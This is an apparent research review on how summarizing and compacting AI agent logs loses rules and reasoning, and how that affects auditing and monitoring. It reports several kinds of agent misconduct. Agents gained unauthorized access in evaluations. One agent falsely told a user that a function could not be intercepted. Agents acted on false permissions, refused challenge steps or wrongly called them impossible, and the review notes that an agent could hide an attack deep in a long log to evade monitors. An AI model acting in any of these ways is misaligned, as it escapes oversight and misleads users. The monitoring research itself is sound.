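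In a small test, pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with the rules pinned and 90% with the rules in the ordinary history. The method also worked when Chen hid the relevant rule among 15 others.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any side constraint to a list. The agent then receives the list along with the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of constraints. With it, the agent followed the constraints on 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing because each question had two options.

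Claude Code has a version of pinning that users must do themselves. Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction can summarize away rules that load only with particular files. It advises users to move any rule that must last into CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder.

Pinning suits rules because they are short, explicit and likely to matter throughout a task. Chen notes that it doesn't cover constraints nobody has stated in a quotable form. It would also miss sentence 3 of the backup log, "The job needs that lock to write", because that is a finding, not an instruction. The agent may not know that its diagnosis depends on this finding until someone questions the diagnosis.

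### Lost decisions and false permissions

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied an agent that lost a finding of this kind. A user had asked the agent to fix unwanted spaces and line breaks in text copied from a terminal program. The agent discovered that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the function couldn't be intercepted.

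Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan:

| What the agent continued from | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Its own messages and a list of its actions, with a tool for searching the full log | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but without access to its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
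| A shortened extract of the log | 12 of 35 |
| The default model-written summary | 13 of 35 |

The discovery and decision were therefore important causes of what the agent did next. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summarizer doesn't receive. Yet it often kept to the plan without that reasoning, as long as it could see its earlier messages and actions, which contained enough clues to infer the plan.

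With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs that continued from its own messages and actions, and in none of the 20 that continued from the default summary. Every one of those summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the function. This replaced the agent's reason for its plan with a reason to abandon the plan. These results come from a single session, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that did best, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

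Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) checked summaries written by two small open-weight models against a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In new tasks, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. These are probably underestimates, because the model judges read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

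False permissions seemed to affect what agents did. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48. The evidence that false restrictions affected agents was weaker. In the main planned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 of 148 with the changed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

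Some false permissions arose because the summary left something out. In one task, Ben Mehta approved a change and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary still described the change as approved. The agent made the change in two of four runs with that summary, and in none of four after Chu replaced the sentence about the approval. A sentence-by-sentence consistency check could miss this error because the log does contain Mehta's approval.

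## Auditing agents from summarized logs

An agent that loses a rule in compaction may break it, and an auditor who reads only a summary of the log may never find out. In an audit, a person or a model checks what an agent did, usually after the fact and against rules the agent should have followed. The full log is the best evidence, but it is often far too long to read.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many transcripts an audit can involve. Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An agent-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet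 access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work.

That search started from a known sign of trouble. Summaries are more useful when auditors don't yet know what to look for, or when the harm lies in a pattern across many interactions.

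### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. A click could be part of a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't tell these apart. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a method that Anthropic uses alongside such classifiers. It has two stages:

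1. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. This summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the types of use, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions.

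The instructions also define levels of harm, and the level the model assigns helps decide which cases people review. The instructions tell the model to flag clearly harmful use even if it isn't on the list, which is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. These are good results, especially since the summarizer was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. But "complete enough" included summaries with minor deficiencies, and whether an omission is minor depends on the question. The raters had harmful use in mind, and someone asking whether an agent had good reasons for an action might have rated the same summaries differently. At 98%, a report based on 300 summaries would also include about six that were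 not complete enough.

Reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The citations make a false accusation easy to catch. But if an interaction summary leaves out the harmful act, the report can't cite it, and the reviewer has no reason to open the original. Finding the omission would require comparing summaries with the originals, as Anthropic's staff did for their sample.

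### The backup log under audit

An auditor of the backup log might want to know several things about the agent's work, and Summaries A and B answer different ones:

| Question | Full log | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence support blaming the backup? | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Did the agent reschedule the backup? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was it reversing a recent change? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
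| Who had moved the backup on Monday? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

If the only rule is that agents must not reschedule backups, both summaries lead to the right verdict because both keep sentence 7. But if agents may undo a change made in the past week and may not make new ones, the verdict depends on sentence 4, which Summary B omits.

If agents must establish the cause of a fault before changing anything, Summary A doesn't show whether the agent did so. The agent knew the job needed the lock, but the summary omits that step. A strict auditor would wrongly fault the agent, while an auditor who fills in the missing step, as model judges sometimes do, would approve. If sentence 3 had been "I have not checked whether the job needs that lock", a summary that dropped it would be identical to Summary A, so neither auditor can distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

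The full log also leaves some questions open. Sentence 4 records that the backup moved on Monday, but not who moved it. If the agent moved it, sentence 7 describes the agent repairing its own mistake.

### Writing the record before the rules

An organization often has to check old logs against a rule it wrote later. For example, it might want to know whether any of its agents ever emailed someone the user hadn't mentioned. Rereading every log for every new rule is expensive, and a summary written for one rule may leave out details needed to check the next one.

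In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative. One model, the writer, reads each log once and produces a factual record called a ledger. It doesn't see the policies (the paper's term for the rules) and is instructed not to include judgements. Later, a separate model call, the reader, receives the ledger and one policy but not the log. It returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

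The main tests used 900 logs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. In half of the SHADE-Arena logs, the agent had completed a hidden side task along with its assigned one. The τ-bench logs came from customer service for airlines and shops, and the τ²-bench logs from phone support, where the customer also used tools. Nagarajan and colleagues wrote several kinds of policy for them:

- atomic policies, which forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase;
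- paraphrases of these that don't name the tool involved;
- compositional policies, which depend on several facts, such as who received an email and which addresses the user had mentioned.

This gave eight sets of policies across the three benchmarks. The writer and the reader were both Gemma-4-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. The best ledgers were chronological prose accounts with a target length of about 1,100 tokens.

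The 12B reader's AUC with these ledgers was at least as high as the same model's with the full log on all eight sets. The difference was statistically significant on four of them. The largest gains, of about 0.15, were on paraphrased policies for τ-bench and τ²-bench. The results for the compositional policies on SHADE-Arena were:

| Policy | Full log, 12B | Full log, 31B | Ledger, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
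| No outside email to an address the user didn't mention | 0.668 | 0.588 | 0.668 |
| No email to anyone the user didn't mention | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.840 |
| No unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | 0.642 | 0.649 | 0.637 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | 0.924 | 0.986 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.777 |

On average, the ledger beat even a 31B model reading the full log, but nearly all of its lead came from the policy about unmentioned recipients. On τ-bench's compositional policies, which required counting orders and adding up amounts, the 31B model did better by 0.080. It was also the strongest at detecting covert sabotage when the instructions described what to look for. The case for ledgers is therefore strongest when the comparison is with a full-log reader of the same size.

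An AUC can be hard to translate into missed cases. With false alarms limited to 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the compositional SHADE-Arena policies. The 31B model caught 45% from the full logs, and the 12B model caught 6%.

### Why a shorter record can work better

A ledger can't contain evidence that the log lacks, so its advantage must come from making the evidence easier to use. One result supports this. Nagarajan and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between the two methods when the 12B model had to list the relevant actions in the full log before deciding. The ledger writer seems to pick out these actions in advance, once for all later policies.

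Ledgers also made the reader depend less on a policy's wording. Rephrasing a τ²-bench policy without the tool's name lowered the 12B model's AUC from 0.971 to 0.816 when it read full logs. With ledgers, the change was less than 0.02 on every benchmark.

To test whether readers used the policy, the researchers made small edits that reversed the correct verdict, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above the total to one cent below it. The 12B model judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs with ledgers and 60% with full logs, while the 31B model did so in 92% with full logs. Verdicts based on ledgers tended to be less stable when an edit should have made no difference, with 74% of pairs right, compared with 86% for the 12B model on full logs.

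The savings depend on the number of policies. Let *w* be the tokens used to write a ledger, *r* the tokens used to check one policy against it, and *f* the tokens used to check one policy against the full log. For *k* separate checks,

ledger cost = w + kr

full-log cost = kf

On SHADE-Arena, *r* is about 2,100 tokens and *f* about 30,100, and the reported token count for a single ledger check implies that *w* is about 31,900. One check therefore uses more tokens with a ledger (about 34,000) than without one (about 30,100), but eight checks use about 48,700 instead of 240,800, or roughly a fifth as many.

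This comparison counts all tokens equally, although generated tokens usually cost more. It also assumes the policies arrive separately. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten policies for calendar tasks into a single call, reading the full log was about as accurate and cost about the same.

Some ledgers were written as continuous prose, and others had seven fixed sections. In a check of 611 actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file, the prose ledgers kept that detail with its action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the sectioned ledgers from the same model. One sectioned ledger merged ten purchases into one line and lost the amount needed to check a spending policy. Checking a policy about recipients requires linking each address to the email sent there, much as sentence 3 of the backup log links the job to the lock.

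A script that lists tool calls can do this with even less compute if the logs include the details of each call. On τ-bench's atomic policies, it scored 0.963 to the ledger's 0.938, though for half the logs its input included tool calls that were missing from the ledger writer's input. On the compositional policies, it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, because it left out the user's messages.

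### Evidence that ledgers lose

The ledgers performed poorly when the evidence was in long tool outputs. In 159 logs of agents using computers, most of the text was file contents and command outputs. The same model detected sabotage with an AUC of 0.770 from the prose ledgers and 0.896 from the full logs. Adding the agent's state-changing actions to a sectioned ledger raised its AUC from 0.743 to 0.855, but the combined text was almost as long as the log. A trained writer did nearly as well with about a quarter as much reading. That system used the full log whenever the writer reached its output limit.

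Two other policies depended on the content of messages. One forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else, and the other forbade transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. The ledgers scored 0.127 lower than the full logs on these policies. A ledger might record that the agent sent an email to a particular address without recording that the email contained someone's medical history.

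On τ²-bench, the ledgers often left out who had acted. The customer could also change settings, so a ledger that recorded a change without naming the customer made the agent look responsible. This caused most of the false alarms on a policy about roaming. The 31B model reading the full logs raised none in those cases. The ledgers included all the right actions but omitted the fact that showed the agent had not broken the policy, which is more damaging than omitting an incidental detail.

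The study's main results also provide little evidence about agents' reasons. Scripts checked the results of successful tool calls to determine whether an agent had broken each policy in the eight sets. The researchers had removed the agents' hidden reasoning from the SHADE-Arena logs before the writer saw them. A high AUC therefore shows that a ledger preserved the agent's actions in enough detail to check them against a rule, but not that it preserved why the agent took them or whether the agent's evidence supported its conclusion.

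In the backup example, a ledger that kept sentence 7 but left out sentence 3 could still get full marks on the question "did the agent reschedule a backup?" If the agent had learned about the lock from a long configuration file, that fact would be in the kind of tool output on which ledgers did badly. If the fact appeared only in hidden reasoning, a writer under the study's conditions would never have seen it. The poor results for message content also give reason for doubt, because an agent's reasons, too, are usually in text rather than in the list of actions.

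### The case against reading everything

A capable model can miss evidence even when it is given the whole log rather than a summary, and logs from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. In 2026, researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of logs in which an agent disabled a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original logs.

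Detection depended on where the dangerous part appeared as well as on the length of the log. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the dangerous part and 100,000 after it, one model without extended thinking caught 5% of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did much better, and newer models may do better still. An agent trying to avoid detection could wait until late in a long session to attack.

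The model detected dangerous actions better when it checked the log at several points as the log grew, because the actions were then more recent. Reminding the model after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones in the middle of a long log.

Summaries don't avoid this problem entirely, because a model still has to read the log to write one. The SHADE-Arena logs in the ledger study had a median length of 27,800 tokens, so the study doesn't show how well a model would write a ledger for a log of 800,000 tokens. Writing the ledger in parts would keep each reading short, but a step in one part might only make sense with a fact from another.

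An agent's account of its own work can also affect an auditor's verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit an assistant's work on 19 tasks. In each task, the assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or broke one of them. The auditor saw the recommendation, a set of customer reviews and, in most conditions, an account of how the assistant had chosen. These accounts ranged from a four-step summary to a detailed walkthrough in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the criterion that the bad recommendation broke.

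The auditors caught at least 99% of bad recommendations regardless of the account, and in almost all of these cases they also named the right criterion. But the more detailed accounts made some of them reject more good recommendations. For the most affected model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one.

On average across the five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of wrongly rejecting a good recommendation by about 44%. Three such steps would raise an auditor's false-alarm rate from 20% to about 43%. But the effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

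Part of the problem was that some reviews didn't say which restaurant they described. Adding that label sharply reduced false alarms, though detailed accounts still caused some. The unlabelled reviews resemble the ledgers that didn't say who had acted. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dashboard that collects every complaint about price but loses the restaurants' names. A word-overlap score would hardly change, but nobody could use the complaints to judge a particular restaurant.

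This experiment is only partly relevant to full logs. The accounts came from templates, and the effect depended on how much checking they described, not just on their length, so thousands of lines of raw command output might not have it. The review that exposed a bad recommendation was also always visible, so the high detection rates don't apply to errors that an agent has hidden or a summary has dropped.

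### Checking the auditor's work

Both summaries and full logs can mislead an auditor, so auditors need a way to detect when this has happened. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, collects current practice. It defines a scanner as any automated method for finding patterns in logs, including keyword searches and queries to a language model. Its steps are to define the purpose, organize the logs, read some of them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results.

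The researchers warn against skipping the step of reading logs, and their own example shows why. When agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges, the researchers read logs and found that some agents had refused to take key steps they considered too dangerous. A search for keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because different models worded them differently. A scanner based on a language model did much better, agreeing with a researcher's labels on 99% of the validation sample. Reviewing the results still revealed cases that the definition of refusal hadn't covered, in which agents gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible.

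The guide recommends making a scanner cite the passages that support its finding, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the log. As with Anthropic's usage reports, this helps with false claims but not with omissions. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing a sample of unflagged logs when a scanner reports only positive findings. They also recommend sampling logs of different lengths and, ideally, hiding the scanner's answers from the people who label the logs. A scanner needs to be validated again when its model changes, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently. They list as an open question how quickly scanners become less reliable as logs get longer.

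Checking unflagged logs is even more important when the scanner reads summaries. If reviewers check its answers against the same summaries, they will miss whatever the summaries left out, and the scanner will look more reliable than it is. They need to read the original logs, including some that looked harmless in summary. For the backup log, they would have to check whether the agent had established that the job needed the lock, even if Summary A seemed convincing.

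This is possible only if the original logs still exist. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping them, because any fact missing from a ledger is missing from every later check. They add that a ledger without a visible violation doesn't prove that the agent complied, and that a person should review the full log before any decision with serious consequences. They didn't test agents that try to make the ledger's writer leave something out.

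## Testing whether a summary keeps the argument

Comparing summaries with the original logs is the most direct way to find missing steps, but it is slow and doesn't show whether an automatic score would have detected them. Three faster tests can narrow the problem down first. Paired deletion tests the metric, reconstruction tests what a reader can derive from the summary, and structure comparison checks whether the conclusion's premises are still in the summary.

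Paired deletion has published results. Structure comparison has published error rates for its parts, but not for its use on whole agent logs and their summaries. Reconstruction, with the controls described below, is a proposal that combines ideas from several studies. Sampling the original logs relies on standard statistics, and Anthropic's staff did a version of it when they rated their usage summaries for completeness.

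### Paired deletion

The test uses texts in which someone has marked one load-bearing sentence and one side detail of equal length. The tester makes two copies of each text, deletes the load-bearing sentence from one and the side detail from the other, and scores both copies against the original. A metric passes if it gives the copy without the load-bearing sentence a lower score, and a tie counts as half a pass. A metric that responds only to length has a pass rate of 50%.

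Summaries A and B form such a pair if "load-bearing" means logically necessary to the diagnosis. ROUGE-1 recall gives both summaries the same score, so it would get exactly 50% on any number of pairs like this one. The simplified BERTScore that counts only identical words passes, because it scores Summary A slightly lower than Summary B. But it fails when the side detail is the line about Priya being on call in Dublin, so it passes one test of two, as guessing would on average.

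A useful test therefore needs many pairs. With *n* independent pairs and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

If a metric is guessing, the standard error of its score on 200 pairs is about 3.5 percentage points, so it has to get about 57% of them right before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from guessing would require nearly 800 pairs. Several pairs from the same log also provide less evidence than the same number from different logs.

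Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, ran a large version of this test on question answering. Using a pool of 2,414 questions, they compared deleting a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer with deleting another sentence of exactly the same token length from the same paragraph. This gave 4,459 pairs across four reader models. They were mainly interested in pairs where neither deletion changed the model's answer, since checking the answer alone is useless there.

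Their own score uses the probabilities that the reader model gives to every possible first token of its answer. If ℓ(full) and ℓ(short) are the lists of log-probabilities with the full and shortened texts, then

SELD = 1 − correlation(ℓ(full), ℓ(short))

A model's top token can stay the same while the relative probabilities of the other tokens shift. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, often misses this shift because it depends mostly on the few most likely tokens.

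| Score | Pairs passed when the answer didn't change |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Embedding similarity of the deleted sentence to the question | 71.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% |
| Word overlap of the deleted sentence with the question | 64.2% |
| Drop in the likelihood of the original answer | 53.9% |

The two text-based scores compare the deleted sentence with the question, so they aren't results for ROUGE or BERTScore, which compare a source with its summary.

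In one case, a model was asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. It answered "No" when given the full text, when only the sentence giving Lang's birthplace was deleted, and when only an equally long sentence about an expedition he led was deleted. SELD was 0.00335 for the birthplace deletion and 0.00091 for the expedition deletion, while Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked the two in the wrong order. Lei and Liu chose this case as an illustration, and SELD did not rank the supporting sentence higher in 528 other pairs.

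A good pass rate isn't enough to justify using a score to approve summaries. When Lei and Liu compared ordinary outputs of the compressor LLMLingua-2 that kept different amounts of supporting text, SELD and two rival scores ranked them correctly only 44% to 56% of the time. Those outputs also differed in many ways that the paired design holds constant. SELD requires the original text and the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Where those are available, scoring takes only about 30 milliseconds per shortened text with a small model and short prompts.

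The side-detail control matters because some scores rise when a text loses a step. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, deleted steps from mathematical solutions that process reward models had scored. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, four steps rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.454. Removing the third step raises the score to 0.648 whether or not the argument needed that step, provided the other scores stay the same.

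Zheng therefore compared necessary deletions with inert ones, using 200 matched pairs for each of two benchmarks. Necessary deletions raised the product score less often than inert ones in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, so the scores did carry some information about necessity. But the two deletions in a pair usually came from different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain the result. Many questions also appeared in several pairs. Allowing for this made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide, which would raise a standard error of 3.5 points to between 4.6 and 6.7.

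### Who labels the load-bearing step

Paired deletion is reliable only if the steps are labelled correctly, and the right way to label them depends on which sense of "load-bearing" is being tested. Rollouts can supply the labels for causal importance. For verdict-relevance, the tester can remove a step and see whether auditors change their conclusion. Labelling steps for logical necessity usually takes human judgement, unless the text is simple enough for a theorem prover.

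Under Zheng's guidelines for mathematics, a step is necessary if a later line needs its calculation, definition or implication. Restatements and commentary count as inert, and the guidelines recommend leaving out ambiguous cases. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases where they would be most useful for improving a metric. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses language puzzles, in which necessity is easier to establish. In one puzzle, deleting the only example that contains the Pali word for "is" makes two questions unanswerable. In another, the deleted example is redundant and the puzzle can still be solved. Most agent logs don't provide such a clear test of whether a step is necessary.

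*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) reports that deleting a key passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 points. The test used 64 questions that models had previously answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it. Because the questions were chosen for this effect, the result shows that the effect repeats in those cases, but not how common it is.

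Overdetermination makes the labels wrong in a subtler way. The annotators behind Lei and Liu's test marked sentences that support an answer, and another sentence may support it just as well. Suppose a share *d* of the marked sentences have such a substitute. A perfect test of logical necessity would do no better than chance on those pairs, so its overall pass rate would be

(1 − d) + d/2 = 1 − d/2

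If 30% of the marked sentences were replaceable, even a perfect test would score only 85%. We can therefore learn little from a metric's distance from 100% until someone has estimated *d*.

The remedy is to delete sets of sentences instead of single ones. In the eight-sentence log where the next run succeeds after the backup moves back, deleting sentences 3 and 8 breaks both arguments against the backup, while deleting 4 and 8 breaks only the second. The two deletions are equally long, because sentences 3 and 4 have seven words each, but only the first leaves the diagnosis unsupported. Finding such sets takes more work than marking a single sentence. If each pair takes ten minutes, labelling 200 pairs takes about 33 hours, which is likely far longer than computing the scores takes.

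### Reconstruction from the summary alone

This test needs a summary, a question that the original argument answers, and a reader, who can be a person or a model. The procedure is:

1. Remove the conclusion from the summary, along with anything that gives it away.
2. Ask the reader to answer the question from what remains.
3. Have the reader cite a sentence for each premise and list any premises that the summary doesn't contain.
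4. Check the citations, and sort the added premises into general rules and particular facts.

The output is an argument with its sources marked. A summary passes if the reader can reach the conclusion from cited premises and rules that an informed person would already accept.

For the backup log, step 1 removes sentence 6. It also removes sentence 7, because moving the backup back reveals what the agent concluded. That leaves sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 in Summary A, and 1, 2, 3 and 5 in Summary B. Summary B passes because a careful reader, asked what caused the timeout, can cite 1, 2 and 3 and add only the rule *w* about locks. Summary A fails because a reader can reach the same answer only by adding that the job needs the lock, which is a particular fact about this job.

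The citations are essential because a correct answer alone is weak evidence. In 63% to 78% of pairs in Lei and Liu's development data, the answer survived both when a key sentence was removed and, separately, when its control was removed. The grading also has to discourage repairing the argument, as it does in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026). There, a complete reconstruction preserves the original argument's gaps, and premises added to fix them count against it. Graders may accept a bridging premise only if the original clearly implies it.

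A reader can still fill a gap without reporting it, so one control is to replace the familiar terms throughout the log with invented ones. If a "dax" timed out while a "fep" held its "zorn", a model's training data can't show whether a dax needs a zorn to write. A reader that names the fep as the cause after seeing only Summary A in these terms must be guessing from the timing or assuming the missing fact. The invented words may also make the task harder, so the reader should try the same task with the full log in the same vocabulary for comparison.

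The other control reverses the rule or fact in question. The tester changes sentence 3 to "The job does not need that lock to write", removes the agent's conclusion, and has the same summarizer shorten both logs. (COVERAGE-TRACE also alters the source, but it rescores a fixed summary.) The original log supports blaming the backup, and the reversed one leaves the cause open. If the summarizer drops sentence 3 from both, the summaries can be identical, and no reader can answer correctly for both except by luck. If a reader blames the backup with probability *q* each time, the chance of being right on both independent attempts is

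q(1 − q)

which is never more than 25%. A summarizer that keeps sentence 3 gives the reader a chance of getting both right every time. This control is especially useful because it works even if the reader is an expert on databases.

One run isn't enough, since a model may fill the gap only sometimes. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests agents in a related way by holding each compacted history fixed and letting the agent continue from it three times. Three attempts at each of four versions (the original, the full log, the invented words and the reversal) would take 12 reader calls per conclusion. The reader calls on summaries take little compute, but the full-log attempts and the new summary of the reversed log require a model to process the whole log.

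If the reader fails even with the full log, its failure with the summary is not evidence against the summary. Hiding the conclusion can also damage the argument. In the eight-sentence log, the second argument needs sentence 7, so the tester would have to reword that sentence neutrally, for example as "The backup later returned to its old time".

When a diagnosis is overdetermined, what should count as a pass depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader of Summary A with sentence 8 added could derive the diagnosis from the change and its reversal, without mentioning the lock. That is enough to judge whether the backup was at fault, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent had good reason to move it, because sentence 8 records something that happened after the move.

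### Comparing the structure of the two texts

Structure comparison extracts the premises and the links between them from both the log and its summary, then checks whether the summary still contains a complete path to the conclusion. Unlike reconstruction, it doesn't require a reader to rediscover the argument, so a reader's background knowledge is less of a problem, but errors in the extraction can make the result wrong.

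*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) translates sentences into first-order logic, a formal language that represents things, their properties and the relations between them. Sentence 3 might become Needs(job, lock), where the predicate is the relation "needs" and its arguments are the things it relates, "job" and "lock". The software turns each formula into a graph and calculates six scores, which cover whether two formulas are equivalent, how much editing would turn one into the other, and how well their predicates and arguments match.

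The predicate score finds the best match in the summary for each predicate in the source, measures the share of arguments they have in common, and averages the results. Suppose each of the log's seven sentences becomes one predicate with two arguments. Six match perfectly in either summary. Summary A has no Needs(job, lock), but Holds(backup, lock) shares one of its two arguments, so the match is 1/2. The missing Moved(backup, Monday) in Summary B also finds a half match. Both summaries score

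(6 + 0.5) / 7 = 0.929

So comparing logical formulas can have the same weakness as comparing words, if it measures only how similar the formulas are and not what follows from them. It would be more useful to give the formulas to a theorem prover, which could check whether the summary's premises and the rule *w* still entail the conclusion.

Translation also introduces errors. The best small translator Siddiqi trained scored 0.788 out of 1 for logical equivalence with reference formulas, compared with 0.855 for GPT-4. Siddiqi removed 33 of 2,836 sentence pairs from one dataset and 488 of 15,000 from another because the translations contained invented material. The experiments group these short pairs by score and don't include summaries of long texts. Siddiqi says the scores correlate strongly with expert judgements but gives no figure.

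Semantic reasoning graphs are closer to what the test requires. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) have a language model list, for each step of a solution, a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to derive it. Linking these sets shows which steps lie on a path to the answer. If *w* is treated as background knowledge, the set for sentence 6 of the backup log is {1, 2, 3}. Summary B keeps all three sentences and Summary A loses one, so checking the summaries against this set distinguishes them.

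Extracting a second graph from the summary could undo this advantage. The method assumes that a path to the answer exists, and its prompt instructs the model to list jointly sufficient steps. Given Summary A, the model might therefore list sentences 1 and 2 as sufficient, which would hide the gap. It is safer to extract the graph from the log alone and then check the summary for each premise the argument needs.

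Liu and colleagues found that when three models extracted graphs from the same mathematical solutions, the links in those graphs agreed closely, with average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. But the models could be making the same mistakes. Removing every step off the path, a partial check on the graphs, changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This is reassuring, although a model can often answer correctly without a step that the written argument needs.

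Comparisons with human diagrams give lower figures. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, Pirozelli and colleagues' system found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and the right links 80.6% of the time. If errors were independent, it would recover all three links in the lock argument about 52% of the time, and in both a log and its summary about 27% of the time. On datasets with stricter scoring, its F1 for links was 20.8 out of 100 for biomedical abstracts and 0.41 for student essays. Much of the problem was matching the exact boundaries of each passage. When the researchers supplied the passages, the scores rose to 51.5 and 22.9. The system's graphs also varied considerably from run to run.

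*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two chains of reasoning without drawing explicit links. It uses a classifier to estimate whether one step entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and then calculates how uncertain the classifier is. The score compares the pattern of uncertainty across all pairs of steps in the two chains. But uncertainty is zero whether the classifier is certain of entailment or certain of contradiction, so the score can treat a supporting step and a conflicting one alike. Testing steps in pairs also misses premises that support a conclusion only when combined, such as sentences 2 and 3.

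A summary can preserve the path to the conclusion and still be unfair if it drops the objections. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) calculates how strongly a summary's arguments support each policy proposal. For one proposal, the strength was 0.89 in a summary by a Claude Haiku model and 0.54 in one by a Claude Sonnet model. The Haiku summary kept three arguments in favour but reduced the opposing arguments to one. A test for undercutters would have to extract attacks as well as support.

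Overdetermination is a problem here too, because Liu and colleagues' graph records only one minimal set for each step. If it recorded the second argument in the eight-sentence log, a summary that kept only the lock argument would fail the test even though it supports the conclusion. The extractor should list every minimal set it can find, but this takes a lot of computation as the log grows. It is also uncertain how much computation the method would need on agent logs, since Liu and colleagues worked with solutions of up to a few thousand tokens and usually asked for 3 to 10 steps.

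### Sampling the original logs

None of the first three tests measures how often a summarizer loses load-bearing steps in real use. To measure that, reviewers need a random sample of summaries and their original logs. They write down each log's conclusion and its reasons before reading the summary, so that the summary can't influence what they look for. They then count the summaries that lost a load-bearing step, in whichever sense they have chosen.

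If the true loss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no losses in *n* summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 summaries with no losses, the bound is about 1%. One loss raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 summaries without a loss. Even at a 1% rate, 1,000 of every 100,000 summaries would be damaged.

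These figures assume that reviewers never miss a loss. If they catch only a share *c* of losses and find none in 300 summaries, the upper bound on the loss rate is roughly 1% divided by *c*. The single-prompt checklist that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions. At that detection rate, the upper bound would be about 2.7%.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of logs as a whole. If only 30 of the 300 logs come from very long sessions, the bound for those sessions is 9.5% even when reviewers find no losses among them. Reviewers who care most about long sessions should sample more of them and calculate a separate rate. They can also read summaries that failed the earlier tests, but should keep those out of the random sample.

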